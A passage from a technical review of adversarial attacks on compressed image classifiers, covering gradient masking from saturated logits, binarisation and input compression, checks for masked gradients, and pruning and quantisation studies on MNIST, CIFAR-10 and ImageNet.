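Multiplication nearly eliminated the ordinary FGSM attack on MNIST but had almost no effect on FGSM aimed at a chosen wrong class. The derivation explains why. To make the network read a 7 as a 1, an attacker lowers the loss for the label 1. The network assigns almost all the probability to 7, so the error signal is about +1 for the 7 and −1 for the 1. Saturation does not shrink this signal, however large the logits are. Multiplication weakened the multi-step version on MNIST but made it twice as successful on CIFAR-10.

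The change barely affected the Carlini–Wagner attack, an optimisation method published in 2017. The attack uses differences between logits and bypasses the softmax, so multiplying the logits only multiplies its objective. It has no fixed budget and searches for a small perturbation that succeeds. On CIFAR-10 the average ℓ2 size of the perturbations it found did grow, from 2.06 for the unprotected network to 3.55 after pruning and 4.31 after both pruning and multiplication. Pruning moves the decision boundary, so it could have increased the size of the perturbation needed. Multiplication leaves the boundary in place if the layer's constants grow by the same factor, so the increase from 3.55 to 4.31 more likely occurred because Wang and colleagues had not retuned the attack for larger logits.

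The perturbation sizes on CIFAR-10 also suggest zero gradients. At ε = 0.25, FGSM's average perturbation had an ℓ2 size of 13.0 against the unprotected network and 3.41 against the multiplied one, about a quarter as large. The ratio was the same at the two smaller budgets. FGSM moves every pixel that has a nonzero gradient by the full ε, so the most likely explanation is that it left many images unchanged.

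### Defensive distillation and binary networks

Defensive distillation was a well-known predecessor of gradient inhibition. The designer trains a "teacher" network with its logits divided by a large constant T, the softmax temperature, and then trains a second network on the teacher's probabilities at the same temperature. At deployment T goes back to 1, which makes the second network's logits far too large for the softmax. Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2017) explain in *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks* that the softmax then saturates and the gradients vanish, so FGSM and the saliency-map attack fail more often. Carlini and Wagner had defeated the defence by 2017, using either a close enough guess at T or a black-box attack.

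Galloway and colleagues noticed that binary networks have a similar effect by accident. Weights of ±1 are much larger than those ordinary training produces, and in one of their MNIST networks the logits were about four times as large as in the full-precision equivalent. They trained full-precision networks, binary networks, and binary networks with a small learned constant that scales the activations back down. The binary networks kept a full-precision first layer. The team attacked each kind with FGSM at ε = 0.3, first using its own gradients and then using a small substitute network trained on 150 images labelled by the target, plus perturbed copies of those images.

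| MNIST network (256 filters in the first layer) | Accuracy under white-box FGSM | Accuracy under transferred FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Full-precision | 17% | 73% |
| Binary | 78% | 39% |
| Binary with a learned scaling constant | 16% | 54% |

The binary network's high accuracy in the white-box column overstates its robustness. It was only half as accurate on the transferred examples as on examples made with its own gradients, even though the transferred examples came from a cruder network that had seen almost no data. Adding a scaling constant left it as weak as the full-precision network under white-box FGSM. Galloway and colleagues warned that the unscaled networks gave a "false notion of security", but they still believed that binarisation helped in other ways, partly because it makes the gradient jagged and partly because it constrains what the network can learn.

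### One constant for each network

Gupta and Ajanthan (2022), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, tested the saturation explanation by repairing the attack. They first ran 20-step PGD with a budget of 8/255 on binary and full-precision networks trained on CIFAR-10. The full-precision networks had almost no robust accuracy, while a ResNet-18 with binary weights had 26.98% and a VGG-16 with binary weights and activations had 78.01%. Starting the attack from 20 random points instead of one lowered the binary networks' figures to 17.91% and 59.26%.

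They then multiplied the logits by a constant β, chosen for the attack, and ran PGD again. A good β has to satisfy two demands that pull against each other. If it is too large the error signal vanishes, and if it is too small the scaled Jacobian does. One of their methods starts by setting β so that the scaled Jacobian neither amplifies nor weakens signals on average (formally, so that the mean of its singular values is 1). If the network's probability for the right class is still within a margin ρ of 1, they lower β until

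β < −log( ρ / ((d − 1)(1 − ρ)) ) / γ

where d is the number of classes and γ is the difference between the largest and smallest logits. They used ρ = 0.01. With ten classes the top of the fraction comes to about 6.8, so a network whose logits span 120 needs a β below 0.057, which amounts to dividing the logits by about 18. The other method tries a range of values and keeps the one that makes the gradient most sensitive to small changes in the image, as measured by the second derivative of the loss. That quantity is zero when the softmax has saturated completely and zero when β is zero, so its maximum lies somewhere useful in between.

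| CIFAR-10 network | Robust accuracy under ordinary PGD | After rescaling the logits |
|---|---|---|
| Full-precision ResNet-18 | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18, binary weights | 26.98% | 0.00% |
| VGG-16, binary weights and activations | 78.01% | 0.01% |
| Full-precision ResNet-18, adversarially trained | 48.73% | 47.17% |
| ResNet-18, binary weights, adversarially trained | 41.34% | 40.67% |

Gupta and Ajanthan describe the extra computation as negligible. The last two rows, which show the better of the two methods, act as a control. Adversarial training builds its protection into the decision boundary, and a better-scaled attack gains a point or two against it. On the ordinary binary networks, rescaling removed all the apparent robustness.

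The choice of β matters. A fixed β of 0.1 weakened PGD against the adversarially trained full-precision network, which then appeared to have 61.27% robust accuracy. Someone who tried only one value could conclude that rescaling doesn't work.

Other repairs also worked, though less reliably. Replacing cross-entropy with AutoAttack's loss, which uses ratios of logit differences, cut the binary-weight ResNet-18's accuracy to 0.00%. Scaling the logits doesn't change this loss because it multiplies the top and bottom of each ratio equally. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, cut the same network's accuracy to 0.41%. A ResNet-18 with binary weights and activations kept 8.57% accuracy under ordinary PGD, 4.57% with the ratio loss and 21.45% under Square Attack, against 0.03% after rescaling. Saturated logits were apparently only part of the difficulty with this network, or the standard attacks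 needed more tuning.

Gupta and Ajanthan found no gradient masking in binary networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Such networks usually keep the first and last layers in full precision and add scaling constants to the layers, because fully binary versions perform badly. Ordinary FGSM and PGD attacks succeeded completely against the ImageNet networks, which had useful gradients but no robustness, much like the scaled networks that Galloway and colleagues trained on MNIST.

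None of this tests gradient inhibition itself, and hashed networks differ from binary ones. But inhibition also produces correctly classified images with very large gaps between their logits, and the repair acts on the logits regardless of how they became so large.

### Compressing the image first

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* describes three kinds of gradient masking, including vanishing gradients and shattered gradients. Shattered gradients arise when a defence includes a step that has no useful derivative, and input compression is a common cause.

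Bit-depth reduction stores each pixel with fewer brightness levels. With three bits there are eight levels, spaced one-seventh apart, so pixels of 0.40 and 0.46 both become 3/7, or about 0.43. Small changes to either pixel don't change the output, so the gradient is exactly zero. If the pixel rises past 0.5, the output jumps to 4/7. JPEG compression also rounds, but it rounds the strengths of patterns within small blocks of the image instead of individual pixels. Both methods are meant to remove small adversarial perturbations while leaving the picture recognisable.

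Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, who wrote the paper, got round this with a method they called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. The attacker runs the defended network, rounding included, to get its output. When carrying the error signal back, the attacker passes it straight through the rounding step as if the rounding were not there. This is a fair approximation, since a compressed image has to look much like the original for the classifier to work. In the example, two steps of 0.06 take the pixel from 0.40 to 0.46 and then to 0.52. The first step leaves the stored value unchanged, and the second moves it to 0.57. Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more of them.

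Researchers tested a new attack on five image transformations that another group had proposed as defences for ImageNet classifiers, including JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction. That group had reported that the best of the five kept accuracy above 60% under the group's strongest attack. The new attack reduced accuracy to 0% against the strongest defence, using the smallest perturbation budget the original group had considered, and made the network output the attackers' chosen wrong class every time.

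Thermometer encoding fared no better. This defence replaces each pixel with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes six ones and four zeros. Its reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031 was 50% without adversarial training and 80% with it. The adapted attack reduced these to 0% and 30%. Adversarial training alone kept close to 50% accuracy against the same kind of attack. Adding the encoding made adversarial training less effective because the network trained against an attack that the encoding had weakened.

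The same objection applies to the redesigned JPEG compression in Wujie Wen's project, called *Feature Distillation* in the poster on CPS-VO. Its output still has to be close to the original image, so an attacker can likewise treat it as the identity function when computing gradients. Any lasting benefit would have to come from what the compression removes, and the attacker can aim the perturbation at what it keeps.

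### Random choices at test time

The remaining kind of masking comes from defences that make a random choice every time the network runs. Stochastic activation pruning, a relative of the pruning used for compression, switches off randomly selected units in each layer and scales up the rest. Weakly active units are more likely to be switched off. Because the selection changes on every run, a gradient calculated on one run is for a different network from the one used on the next.

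An attacker can overcome a randomised defence by taking several gradients at the same image and following their average, a method called Expectation over Transformation. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* used ten random draws per step against stochastic activation pruning, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 9% at ε = 0.015 and to 0% at ε = 0.031. The defence's designers had tested it only with a single gradient step. Another randomised defence resized and padded each image at random. Its designers had dismissed an attack over all the random choices as "computationally impossible", but averaging over a sample of them reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0%.

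This bears on the strongest result in Galloway and colleagues' paper, which came from drawing the binary weights of one layer at random on every run. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, their network with 64 filters kept 71% accuracy after 100 steps, when almost every full-precision network had reached zero. They explained that the attacker faces a different network at every step. But accuracy fell to 38% after 1,000 steps, so the attack had not finished at 100. The attack also followed one random gradient at a time, so the result shows that randomness slows an attacker who doesn't account for it.

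Carlini and colleagues suggest a way to separate the two effects. The tester first fixes the random choice and checks that the attack succeeds against the resulting network. If it fails, something other than randomness is blocking it, and the tester should find out what. Once the attack succeeds, the tester gradually restores the randomness and measures how much the success rate drops.

### Signs of a masked gradient

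Athalye, Carlini and Wagner drew up five warning signs. Each describes something that could not happen if the gradient attack were working properly.

- **One step beats many steps.** A multi-step attack can do everything that a single step can, so if FGSM succeeds more often than PGD, PGD has probably got stuck.
- **A black-box attack beats a white-box attack.** The white-box attacker has strictly more information. The binary MNIST network failed this check, with 39% accuracy under transferred examples and 78% under its own gradients.
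- **An unlimited budget does not give 100% success.** With no limit, the attacker could swap in a picture of something else.
- **Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.** The suggested test is 100,000 or more random points within the budget.
- **A larger budget does not bring more success.** In Wang and colleagues' tests, ordinary FGSM on the pruned and multiplied MNIST network succeeded 1.1% of the time at ε = 0.1, at 0.15 and at 0.25.

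A defence can pass some of these checks and still mask its gradients. When Gupta and Ajanthan tested a binary ResNet-18, extra attack steps didn't improve the attack, and a transfer attack from a full-precision network beat the white-box one, both signs of masking. The network did pass one check, since a larger budget raised the attack's success rate. They attributed this to PGD's random starting point. PGD first moves the image to a random point within the budget, and a larger random move does some damage by itself. They treated one failed check as enough to suspect masking.

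Some researchers now report the result of each check. *Towards Achieving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Feature Consistency Across Bit Planes* (2020) proposes a training method for image classifiers and reports that multi-step attacks are stronger than FGSM, white-box attacks are stronger than black-box ones, and gradient-based attacks are stronger than gradient-free ones. It also reports that attacks with no limit on perturbation size succeed 100% of the time, and that the loss rises steadily as the perturbation grows. Models that pass such checks tend to be only modestly robust. On ImageNet, the method had 32.91% accuracy under a 20-step attack, compared with 43.43% for adversarial training with PGD.

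Passing all five checks doesn't prove that a defence works, either. Carlini and colleagues warn that some completely ineffective defences would probably satisfy their whole checklist, which is much longer.

### Where saturation does get in the way

An attacker who can only query a network, and sees its probabilities but not its logits, can't divide the logits by 60. The network returns a probability of 1.0000 for the right class both before and after a small change to the image, so the attacker's estimate of the gradient is zero.

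This attacker has to use a method that needs less information from the network. Carlini and colleagues recommend including at least one attack that uses only the final label, such as the Boundary Attack. This attack starts from an image that the network already misclassifies and moves it step by step towards the original while keeping it misclassified. The researchers report that it often finds perturbations as small as those found by the best white-box attacks, but needs many more queries. Transfer attacks avoid the problem by taking their gradients from a different network.

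So an enlarged last layer might hinder an attacker who depends on probability scores. That is a much narrower claim than general robustness, and Liu and colleagues' tests cannot support it because they gave the attacker full access to the weights.

### How far to trust an adaptive test

Researchers have a poor record of testing their own defences. Nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven of them relied on masked gradients, and Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke six of those completely and one partly. Most researchers who proposed defences after that included adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the defence being tested. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defences from recent major conferences and got round every one, though almost all had been tested with adaptive attacks. A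 common fault was to reuse an adaptive attack that had beaten an earlier defence without asking how the new defence differed.

Liu and Wen deserve some credit for running adaptive attacks, and a hashed classifier with a different decision boundary could in principle move adversarial examples further away. But the other half of their defence suppresses and randomises the gradient, and both effects have known countermeasures. A convincing adaptive test would rescale the logits or attack their differences directly, average the gradient over many random draws, and transfer examples from the same network with the inhibition removed. It would also report each attack's success rate at several budgets. Without such results, readers can't tell from the abstract whether the attacks failed because few adversarial examples remained or because the defence had erased the gradient the attackers were following.

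Inhibition adds a constant to the weights after training, whereas hashing on its own, like pruning and quantisation, sets them through training, which can move the decision boundary. Testing whether a compressed network's boundary lies further from the images than the original's requires attacks that are unaffected by the size of the logits.

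## Are compressed models more robust than the originals?

Compression without adversarial training does not reliably make a network harder to attack. Moderate pruning sometimes helps a little against weak attacks, and heavy pruning usually hurts. Under PGD at the usual perturbation budgets, an ordinary network fails almost completely, compressed or not. At smaller budgets, the type of compression matters. Removing whole units or reducing a layer's rank tends to shrink the perturbation needed to fool the network, while removing scattered weights can increase it.

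### Conflicting results on pruning

In *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018) made a careful early case that pruning helps. They trained small networks on MNIST and deeper ones on CIFAR-10, then pruned them in rounds. Each round removed the third of the remaining weights closest to zero and retrained the network on clean images. They attacked the pruned networks with FGSM, a randomised variant of FGSM, the Carlini–Wagner attack and DeepFool. Like the Carlini–Wagner attack, DeepFool searches for the smallest successful ℓ2 perturbation. It treats the network as linear around the image, steps to the nearest decision boundary of that linear version and repeats. Robustness rose as they pruned more weights, up to a threshold, and then fell sharply.

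Their explanation starts from a known guarantee. If a network assigns image x to class y, no perturbation smaller than

min over k of (g_y(x) − g_k(x)) / L_k

can change the answer. Here g_y and g_k are the logits of the predicted class and a rival class, and L_k is the local Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which the gap between those two logits can change near the image. This is the ratio of logit gap to Jacobian again, with a worst-case rate in the denominator. Guo and colleagues proved that an upper limit on L_k shrinks, on average, as a network loses more of its weights at random.

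The theorem covers only the denominator. Pruning can also shrink the gap in the numerator, and in practice it removes the smallest weights, not random ones. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that accepted the paper, wrote that the sharp fall after the threshold raised doubts about the proof. The theorem is compatible with that fall if the gap shrinks sharply once the network has too little capacity, but then engineers cannot use the theorem to decide how much to prune.

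Guo and colleagues showed the danger with two heavily pruned MNIST networks that they downloaded along with their dense originals.

| Network | Weights removed | Accuracy under FGSM | Average ℓ2 perturbation found by DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, original | 0% | 26.6% | 1.39 |
| Fully connected, pruned | 98.2% | 38.2% | 1.11 |
| Convolutional, original | 0% | 78.9% | 2.72 |
| Convolutional, pruned | 99.1% | 67.9% | 1.74 |

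Pruning made the fully connected network look more robust under one attack and less robust under the other.

Jordao and Pedrini (2021), in *On the Effect of Pruning on Adversarial Robustness*, removed whole filters and layers from CIFAR-10 networks, then trained the remaining networks for another 200 epochs (passes through the training images) without adversarial examples. They argued that pruning acts as regularisation, which keeps a network from fitting accidental details of its training images. Removing filters raised accuracy under FGSM at 8/255 by 3.68 percentage points for ResNet56 and 0.64 for MobileNetV2, but lowered it by 2.21 for VGG16. Clean accuracy rose slightly for all three. Jordao and Pedrini also counted blurring, contrast changes and a black square over the middle of the image as attacks, but these changes don't test adversarial robustness because they aren't optimised against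 the network.

Wang, Ding and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Robustness of Pruned Neural Networks*, found instead that pruned networks kept their original accuracy but were more vulnerable to attack. They suspected that pruning had reduced the networks' capacity. Pavlitska and colleagues, who reviewed this literature, add that the pruned networks did worse than the originals under FGSM and that neither kind withstood PGD. They also describe the evidence as more limited than that of the positive studies.

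### Retraining and the missing PGD test

Pavlitska and colleagues point out that both positive studies retrained their networks after pruning and that neither reported results for PGD. They conclude that skipping retraining strongly weakens robustness.

Retraining also makes the comparison harder to interpret. Further training on images that a network already classifies correctly can enlarge its logits, which makes FGSM less effective without moving the decision boundary. Isolating the effect of pruning would require training the unpruned network for the same 200 extra epochs. Jordao and Pedrini found that removing a single filter or layer without retraining could raise robustness while lowering clean accuracy by less than one percentage point, so retraining may not explain all of the gains. Guo and colleagues' ℓ2 results are less affected by this problem, since the Carlini–Wagner attack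 works on differences between logits.

O'Brien Weiss, Alves and Kundu (2022), in *Hardening DNNs against Transfer Attacks during Network Compression using Greedy Adversarial Pruning*, ran the PGD test that the positive studies lacked. They pruned four CIFAR-10 architectures to between a half and a thirty-second of their original size, using five conventional methods that all removed scattered weights. They then fine-tuned every network for 40 epochs and attacked it with ten steps of PGD at 8/255. ResNet20 became slightly more robust as it shrank. The robustness of the other three fluctuated without a pattern, and no method gave enough protection to count as a defence.

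The earlier disagreement therefore matters less than it seems, because a competent attacker would break both networks even if one scores three or four points higher under FGSM. The gain may still reflect where the decision boundary lies, but it gives an engineer no reason to rely on pruning for protection.

### A layer's strength in a few directions

Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, explain why structured compression in particular should make a network easier to attack. They compare two measures of a layer's weight matrix W. The Frobenius norm, ‖W‖_F, is the square root of the sum of the squared weights and measures the overall size of W. The spectral norm, ‖W‖₂, is the largest factor by which W can lengthen an input.

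Low-rank factorisation uses the singular value decomposition of a weight matrix W. Each component of the decomposition has its own input direction, which W stretches by a factor called a singular value. The largest singular value is the spectral norm, and the square root of the sum of the squared singular values is the Frobenius norm. A matrix compresses well by low-rank factorisation when a few singular values dominate. If the Frobenius norm stays the same, those few have to be large, and so does the spectral norm.

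Take two 100 × 100 matrices of equal overall size.

| | Identity matrix | Rank-one matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 1 on the diagonal, 0 elsewhere | 0.1 everywhere |
| Singular values | one hundred 1s | one 10 and ninety-nine 0s |
| Frobenius norm | 10 | 10 |
| Spectral norm | 1 | 10 |

Low-rank factorisation would store the second matrix as two lists of 100 numbers instead of 10,000 entries, but it could not shrink the first without discarding some directions.

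Suppose an attacker raises each of the 100 inputs by 0.05, a perturbation of length 0.5. The identity matrix leaves it unchanged. The rank-one matrix moves every output by 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5, so the perturbation comes out with length 5. The matrix also stretches the clean image, but only the part that points in the sensitive direction. If the image has length 10 and a component of 2 in that direction, its output has length 20. The perturbation has therefore grown from 5% of the signal to 25%, because the attacker could aim all of it in the sensitive direction.

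Barsbey and colleagues' theorem turns this into a bound for any matrix of width h:

‖W‖₂ ≤ (1 − r)/(1 − β) × (√h / k) × ‖W‖_F

Here k is the number of singular values that count as dominant, and r is the share of the sum of all singular values that falls outside those k. The spread β describes how unequal the dominant ones are: the k-th largest is (1 − β) times the largest. The proof takes three steps:

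1. The k dominant singular values add up to (1 − r) of the total.
2. Each of them is at least (1 − β) times the largest, so k(1 − β)‖W‖₂ is at most (1 − r) times the total.
3. The total of h numbers is never more than √h times the square root of the sum of their squares, which here is √h × ‖W‖_F.

The upper bound rises as k falls, so a more compressible matrix may have a larger spectral norm, but a rising upper bound does not prove that the norm itself rises. For the identity matrix (k = 100, with r and β both 0), the bound is 1, which is exact. For the rank-one matrix (k = 1), it is 100, ten times the true value. The paper's appendix adds a lower bound, √((1 − h·r²)/k) × ‖W‖_F, which is exact for both matrices, at 1 and 10 respectively. This lower bound shows that concentration does raise the spectral norm.

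A second part of the theorem covers ℓ∞ attacks and the removal of whole units. The relevant norm is the largest total of absolute weights going into any single unit, which is the most that unit's sum can change when every input changes by one. In the earlier example of a unit with 784 inputs, the attacker could shift the sum by 3.9. If training stops using most of the units and doubles the weights of the rest, the attacker can shift the sums of the remaining units by 7.8. An engineer would keep these dominant units when pruning.

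To bound a whole network, Barsbey and colleagues multiply the layers' bounds and correct the product with "alignment" terms, which are at most 1. These terms are needed because a perturbation that one layer amplifies may come out in a direction that has little effect on the next layer. For a two-class network, an attack can then raise the loss by at most its budget times the corrected product times the size of the final layer's weights.

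Multiplying all of a network's weights by a constant greater than 1 would raise all these norms without moving the decision boundary. That is why the theorem separates a matrix's structure from its overall size, and why Barsbey and colleagues held the Frobenius norm fixed in their first experiments.

### Testing the theorem

Barsbey and colleagues mostly attacked compressible networks that still had all their weights. They made the networks compressible during training, either with penalties that push whole rows of weights or many singular values towards zero, or by building each layer as a product of two thin matrices. This separates the effect of compressibility from the damage that a particular pruning method does.

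The first test used an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 400 units. Strengthening the penalty on singular values let the network keep its accuracy under heavier compression, but its accuracy under attack fell sharply. The perturbations also lined up more closely with the dominant directions and displaced the hidden layer's output further. In a similar network trained on CIFAR-10, PGD settled on one strong direction for a single image by the sixth step. NES, a black-box attack that estimates gradients from random trial perturbations, also found the sensitive directions but took about 200 steps.

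The main attack was AutoPGD, the form of PGD that AutoAttack uses. The pattern held for fully connected networks, ResNet18, VGG16, a wide ResNet and several transformers, which compare all parts of an image with one another. FGSM, the full AutoAttack and Square Attack showed the same pattern on ResNet18. The Square Attack result matters most, since masked gradients cannot explain it.

One of the transformers, pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on photographs of house numbers, shows how little a clean test can reveal.

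| Strength of the penalty on rows of weights | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.9% | 38.4% |
| 0.01 | 88.0% | 32.6% |
| 0.05 | 88.1% | 15.5% |
| 0.1 | 87.5% | 8.3% |

After compression, clean accuracy fell by little more than one percentage point, but robust accuracy fell by more than three-quarters. Tests on clean images alone would not have revealed this loss of robustness.

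These figures come from small perturbation budgets. For networks without full adversarial training, Barsbey and colleagues used a quarter of the usual budget (2/255 for ℓ∞ attacks) because at 8/255 there was no robust accuracy left to compare. An ordinary vision transformer on CIFAR-10 had 11.1% robust accuracy at 2/255, 0.2% at 4/255 and none at 8/255.

Barsbey and colleagues compared the bound with measured robustness in a network with two hidden layers of 300 units, trained to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, as they varied the rank of its layers. The bound had a correlation of 0.947 with the measured gap between attacked and ordinary loss, but it was about ten times larger than that gap. It therefore ranks these networks well without predicting the size of the gap for any of them. The experiment covered only one small design on an easy task, so the high correlation may not hold in a large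 network.

The theory predicts that concentrated weights, but not larger weights alone, make a network vulnerable to universal adversarial examples, which are single perturbations that work on many different images. Larger weights make a network more sensitive around each image, but only concentration creates directions that are sensitive for every image. Barsbey and colleagues varied the two separately in a fully connected network. Raising the Frobenius norm of the weights made it more vulnerable only to ordinary attacks, while raising compressibility made it more vulnerable to universal ones too. Conversely, training a ResNet18 against universal perturbations made its dominant filters more equal in size.

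### Where the theorem and the pruning studies meet

These results cover structured compression, and the identity matrix suggests why scattered pruning may differ. In a 100 × 100 identity matrix, 99% of the entries are zero, yet the matrix has the smallest possible spectral norm for its size. The theorem's ℓ∞ bound also falls when each unit relies on fewer of its inputs. Barsbey and colleagues tested this by adding a penalty on individual weights. The penalty offset the harm from concentrating strength in a few units under ℓ∞ attacks, but it did not help low-rank layers under ℓ2 attacks. So Guo and colleagues could see gains from removing scattered weights that an engineer would not get from removing whole filters.

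In practice, the weights' overall size does not stay fixed, because the usual penalty for structured pruning shrinks the weights as well as concentrating them. When Barsbey and colleagues used that penalty on ResNet18, robustness rose at very low penalty strengths before it fell, which would fit the small gains that Jordao and Pedrini found. Barsbey and colleagues acknowledge that a real compression method may do harm by concentrating weights and good by shrinking them, and that their theory does not yet predict which effect will be larger.

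They disagree with Pavlitska and colleagues about retraining. When they pruned filters from an adversarially trained ResNet18 and then fine-tuned it, robust accuracy fell much faster than clean accuracy, and they treat the fine-tuning itself as a source of vulnerability. However, the starting points differ, and an ordinary network has little robustness to lose in fine-tuning.

### Rounding and error amplification

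Lin, Gan and Han (2019) found in *Defensive Quantization* that rounding a network's activations, the values that pass from one layer to the next, usually makes the network less robust, even though rounding can erase small changes and so ought to help.

Suppose activations run from 0 to 6 and the device stores them with three bits, which gives eight levels about 0.86 apart. An activation of 2.0 rounds to 1.71. If a perturbation adds 0.1, the result still rounds to 1.71, so rounding removes the perturbation. If it adds 0.2, the activation crosses the midpoint and rounds to 2.57, so rounding increases the change from 0.2 to 0.86.

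Lin and colleagues measured how three-bit rounding affects adversarial perturbations after the first convolutional layer of a wide ResNet, using 128 CIFAR-10 images. Rounding reduced the relative distance between clean and perturbed activations when the pixel budget was small, but increased it once the budget passed 3/255. The problem worsens in deeper layers because each layer can enlarge the perturbation before the next rounding, an effect Lin and colleagues call error amplification.

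Their remedy, Defensive Quantization, keeps perturbations small enough for rounding to erase. During training it adds a penalty on ‖WᵀW − I‖² for each layer, where I is the identity matrix. The penalty is zero when all of W's singular values equal 1, so it pushes each layer towards the identity matrix in the earlier example and away from the rank-one matrix. The table gives results for FGSM at 8/255.

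| Bits per activation | Clean accuracy, ordinary rounding | Under FGSM, ordinary rounding | Under FGSM, Defensive Quantization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 (no rounding) | 94.8% | 39.3% | 49.1% |
| 5 | 94.7% | 30.2% | 51.8% |
| 4 | 93.9% | 19.0% | 49.8% |
| 3 | 92.8% | 14.1% | 51.3% |
| 2 | 84.9% | 8.5% | 50.4% |
| 1 | 42.0% | 9.0% | 51.3% |

Ordinary rounding to five bits leaves clean accuracy intact but lowers accuracy under attack by nine points. Rounding no longer hurts once the penalty is applied (last column). But most of the improvement comes from the penalty, which adds almost ten points without any rounding. Rounding adds at most another 2.7 points.

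Defensive Quantization helps little against PGD, a stronger attack. At 8/255, the ordinary network kept 1% accuracy and the one with Defensive Quantization kept 4%. At 2/255 the figures were 56% and 62%. Lin and colleagues report that their method consistently improves accuracy under black-box attack, but their CIFAR-10 results contradict this for networks without adversarial training. Against PGD examples from a separately trained VGG-16 at 8/255, accuracy fell from 64% to 50% when they added the method.

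### Why quantisation studies disagree

Some of the favourable results on quantisation come from masked gradients, as with the saturated logits of binary networks. Lin and colleagues found another case when they repeated an earlier experiment that combined adversarial training with two-bit activations bounded by tanh, a smooth S-shaped function. Accuracy under white-box attack rose from 50.5% to 71.0%, while accuracy under transferred black-box attack fell from 65.6% to 61.6%. The black-box attack was now more effective than the white-box one, which is a sign of masked gradients. When the activations were clipped between 0 and 6 instead of passed through tanh, white-box accuracy was 48.9%, slightly worse than without rounding.

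The number of bits also matters. Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues (2020), in *To Compress or Not to Compress*, rounded the weights and activations of two small networks and found that attacks worked about equally well at every precision above eight bits. O'Brien Weiss and colleagues found that rounding to eight bits after training had a negligible effect. This is expected, because eight bits give 256 levels, which are only 0.02 apart on a scale from 0 to 6, so rounding can neither erase nor enlarge an adversarial perturbation much.

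At four bits, Zhao and colleagues saw slight protection, whereas Lin and colleagues had seen harm. Zhao and colleagues used a four-bit format with only one bit for whole numbers, so it cut off large values as well as rounding. About 90% of the weights in their CIFAR-10 network became zero. They suggest that the cut-off makes it harder for an attacker to drive one activation far above the others. DeepFool worked particularly poorly against the rounded networks, because it makes very small perturbations that may not reach the next rounding level. This matches Lin and colleagues' results for small perturbation budgets, but it is weak evidence of protection because an attacker could take larger steps.

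### Attacks that carry over from the original

Engineers often compress a public model and ship the result, which gives an attacker two networks to work with. Zhao and colleagues tested three situations. In the first, the attacker has the compressed network and attacks it directly. In the second, the attacker has only the original and uses it to make adversarial examples that may also fool the compressed copy. In the third, the attacker buys a device, extracts the compressed network and uses it to attack the hidden original. For example, a burglar could study a cheap security camera to defeat a more expensive system from the same company.

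The experiments used networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and three iterative attacks, chosen because their examples transfer poorly between networks. Only 7% of DeepFool's examples transferred to a second MNIST network with the same architecture but a different random initialisation, and 60% transferred to a second CIFAR-10 network. If examples from these attacks still transferred between a network and its compressed copy, examples from other attacks would probably transfer at least as well.

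When pruning was light, adversarial examples made on the original network also fooled the pruned one, and vice versa. Examples made on the original worked slightly less well against networks pruned to the fewest weights that preserved their accuracy. Examples made on extremely sparse networks no longer fooled the original, but those networks had lost too much accuracy to be worth deploying. Zhao and colleagues suggest that examples transfer because pruning mostly preserves the features the original learned, so both networks make the same mistakes. They compare the risk to Heartbleed, a software flaw that forced companies to patch many unrelated systems at once.

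Greedy Adversarial Pruning, which O'Brien Weiss and colleagues proposed in 2022, is meant to break this similarity. It makes adversarial examples on the original network, calculates how the loss on them changes with each weight, and removes the weights with the largest positive gradients, which are supposed to contribute most to the mistakes. The rule is crude, because a positive gradient means that raising the weight raises the loss, so setting a negative weight to zero also raises it.

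When the method ranked weights across the whole network, the pruned networks classified adversarial examples made against the original network almost as accurately as clean images, at every compression rate and in all four architectures. A version that ranked weights layer by layer mostly failed to learn the task. O'Brien Weiss and colleagues made the adversarial examples from training images, which the pruning had also used, so the result may overstate the method's benefit. Random pruning also blocked many of these examples at low compression, which suggests that part of the benefit comes from changing the network substantially, regardless of which weights are removed.

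When O'Brien Weiss and colleagues ran PGD directly on the pruned networks, the protection disappeared. Pruning had moved the decision boundary away from one set of adversarial examples but left others nearby. The method could therefore slow down an attacker who has only the public original, but not one who has extracted the pruned network from a device. Even an attacker with only the original could prune it by the same rule and build new examples on that copy.

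## Can a model be both small and adversarially trained?

A network can be both small and adversarially trained, but it loses some robustness as it shrinks. On CIFAR-10, pruning methods designed to preserve robustness can remove 90% of the weights from an adversarially trained ResNet-18 while lowering its robust accuracy by roughly one to four percentage points. Removing 99% usually lowers it by seven points or more. There is much less evidence on whether a pruned network outperforms one that was small from the start.

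### Why robustness takes capacity

Mądry and colleagues tested their argument that robust networks need more capacity by training MNIST networks of increasing size. The smallest had two filters in its first layer, four in its second and 64 hidden units, and each later network was twice the size of the one before. With PGD training at ε = 0.3, larger networks reached a lower loss on adversarial examples. The smallest networks gave every image the same label after this training, although they could learn the task from clean images.

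A small network that learns to give every image the same answer has found a legitimate solution to the adversarial training problem. A network that always answers "7" is perfectly robust, because no perturbation changes its answer. If a network is too small to keep its decision boundary away from every digit, ignoring the image can give a lower worst-case loss than drawing a boundary that an attacker can cross almost everywhere.

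In 2021, Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke gave a theoretical reason why size matters, which they called a universal law of robustness. Suppose a training set has n images of d pixels each, with some noise in the labels. For broad classes of data, they proved that a network with p parameters that fits the labels more closely than the noise level must have a Lipschitz constant of at least roughly

√(nd / p)

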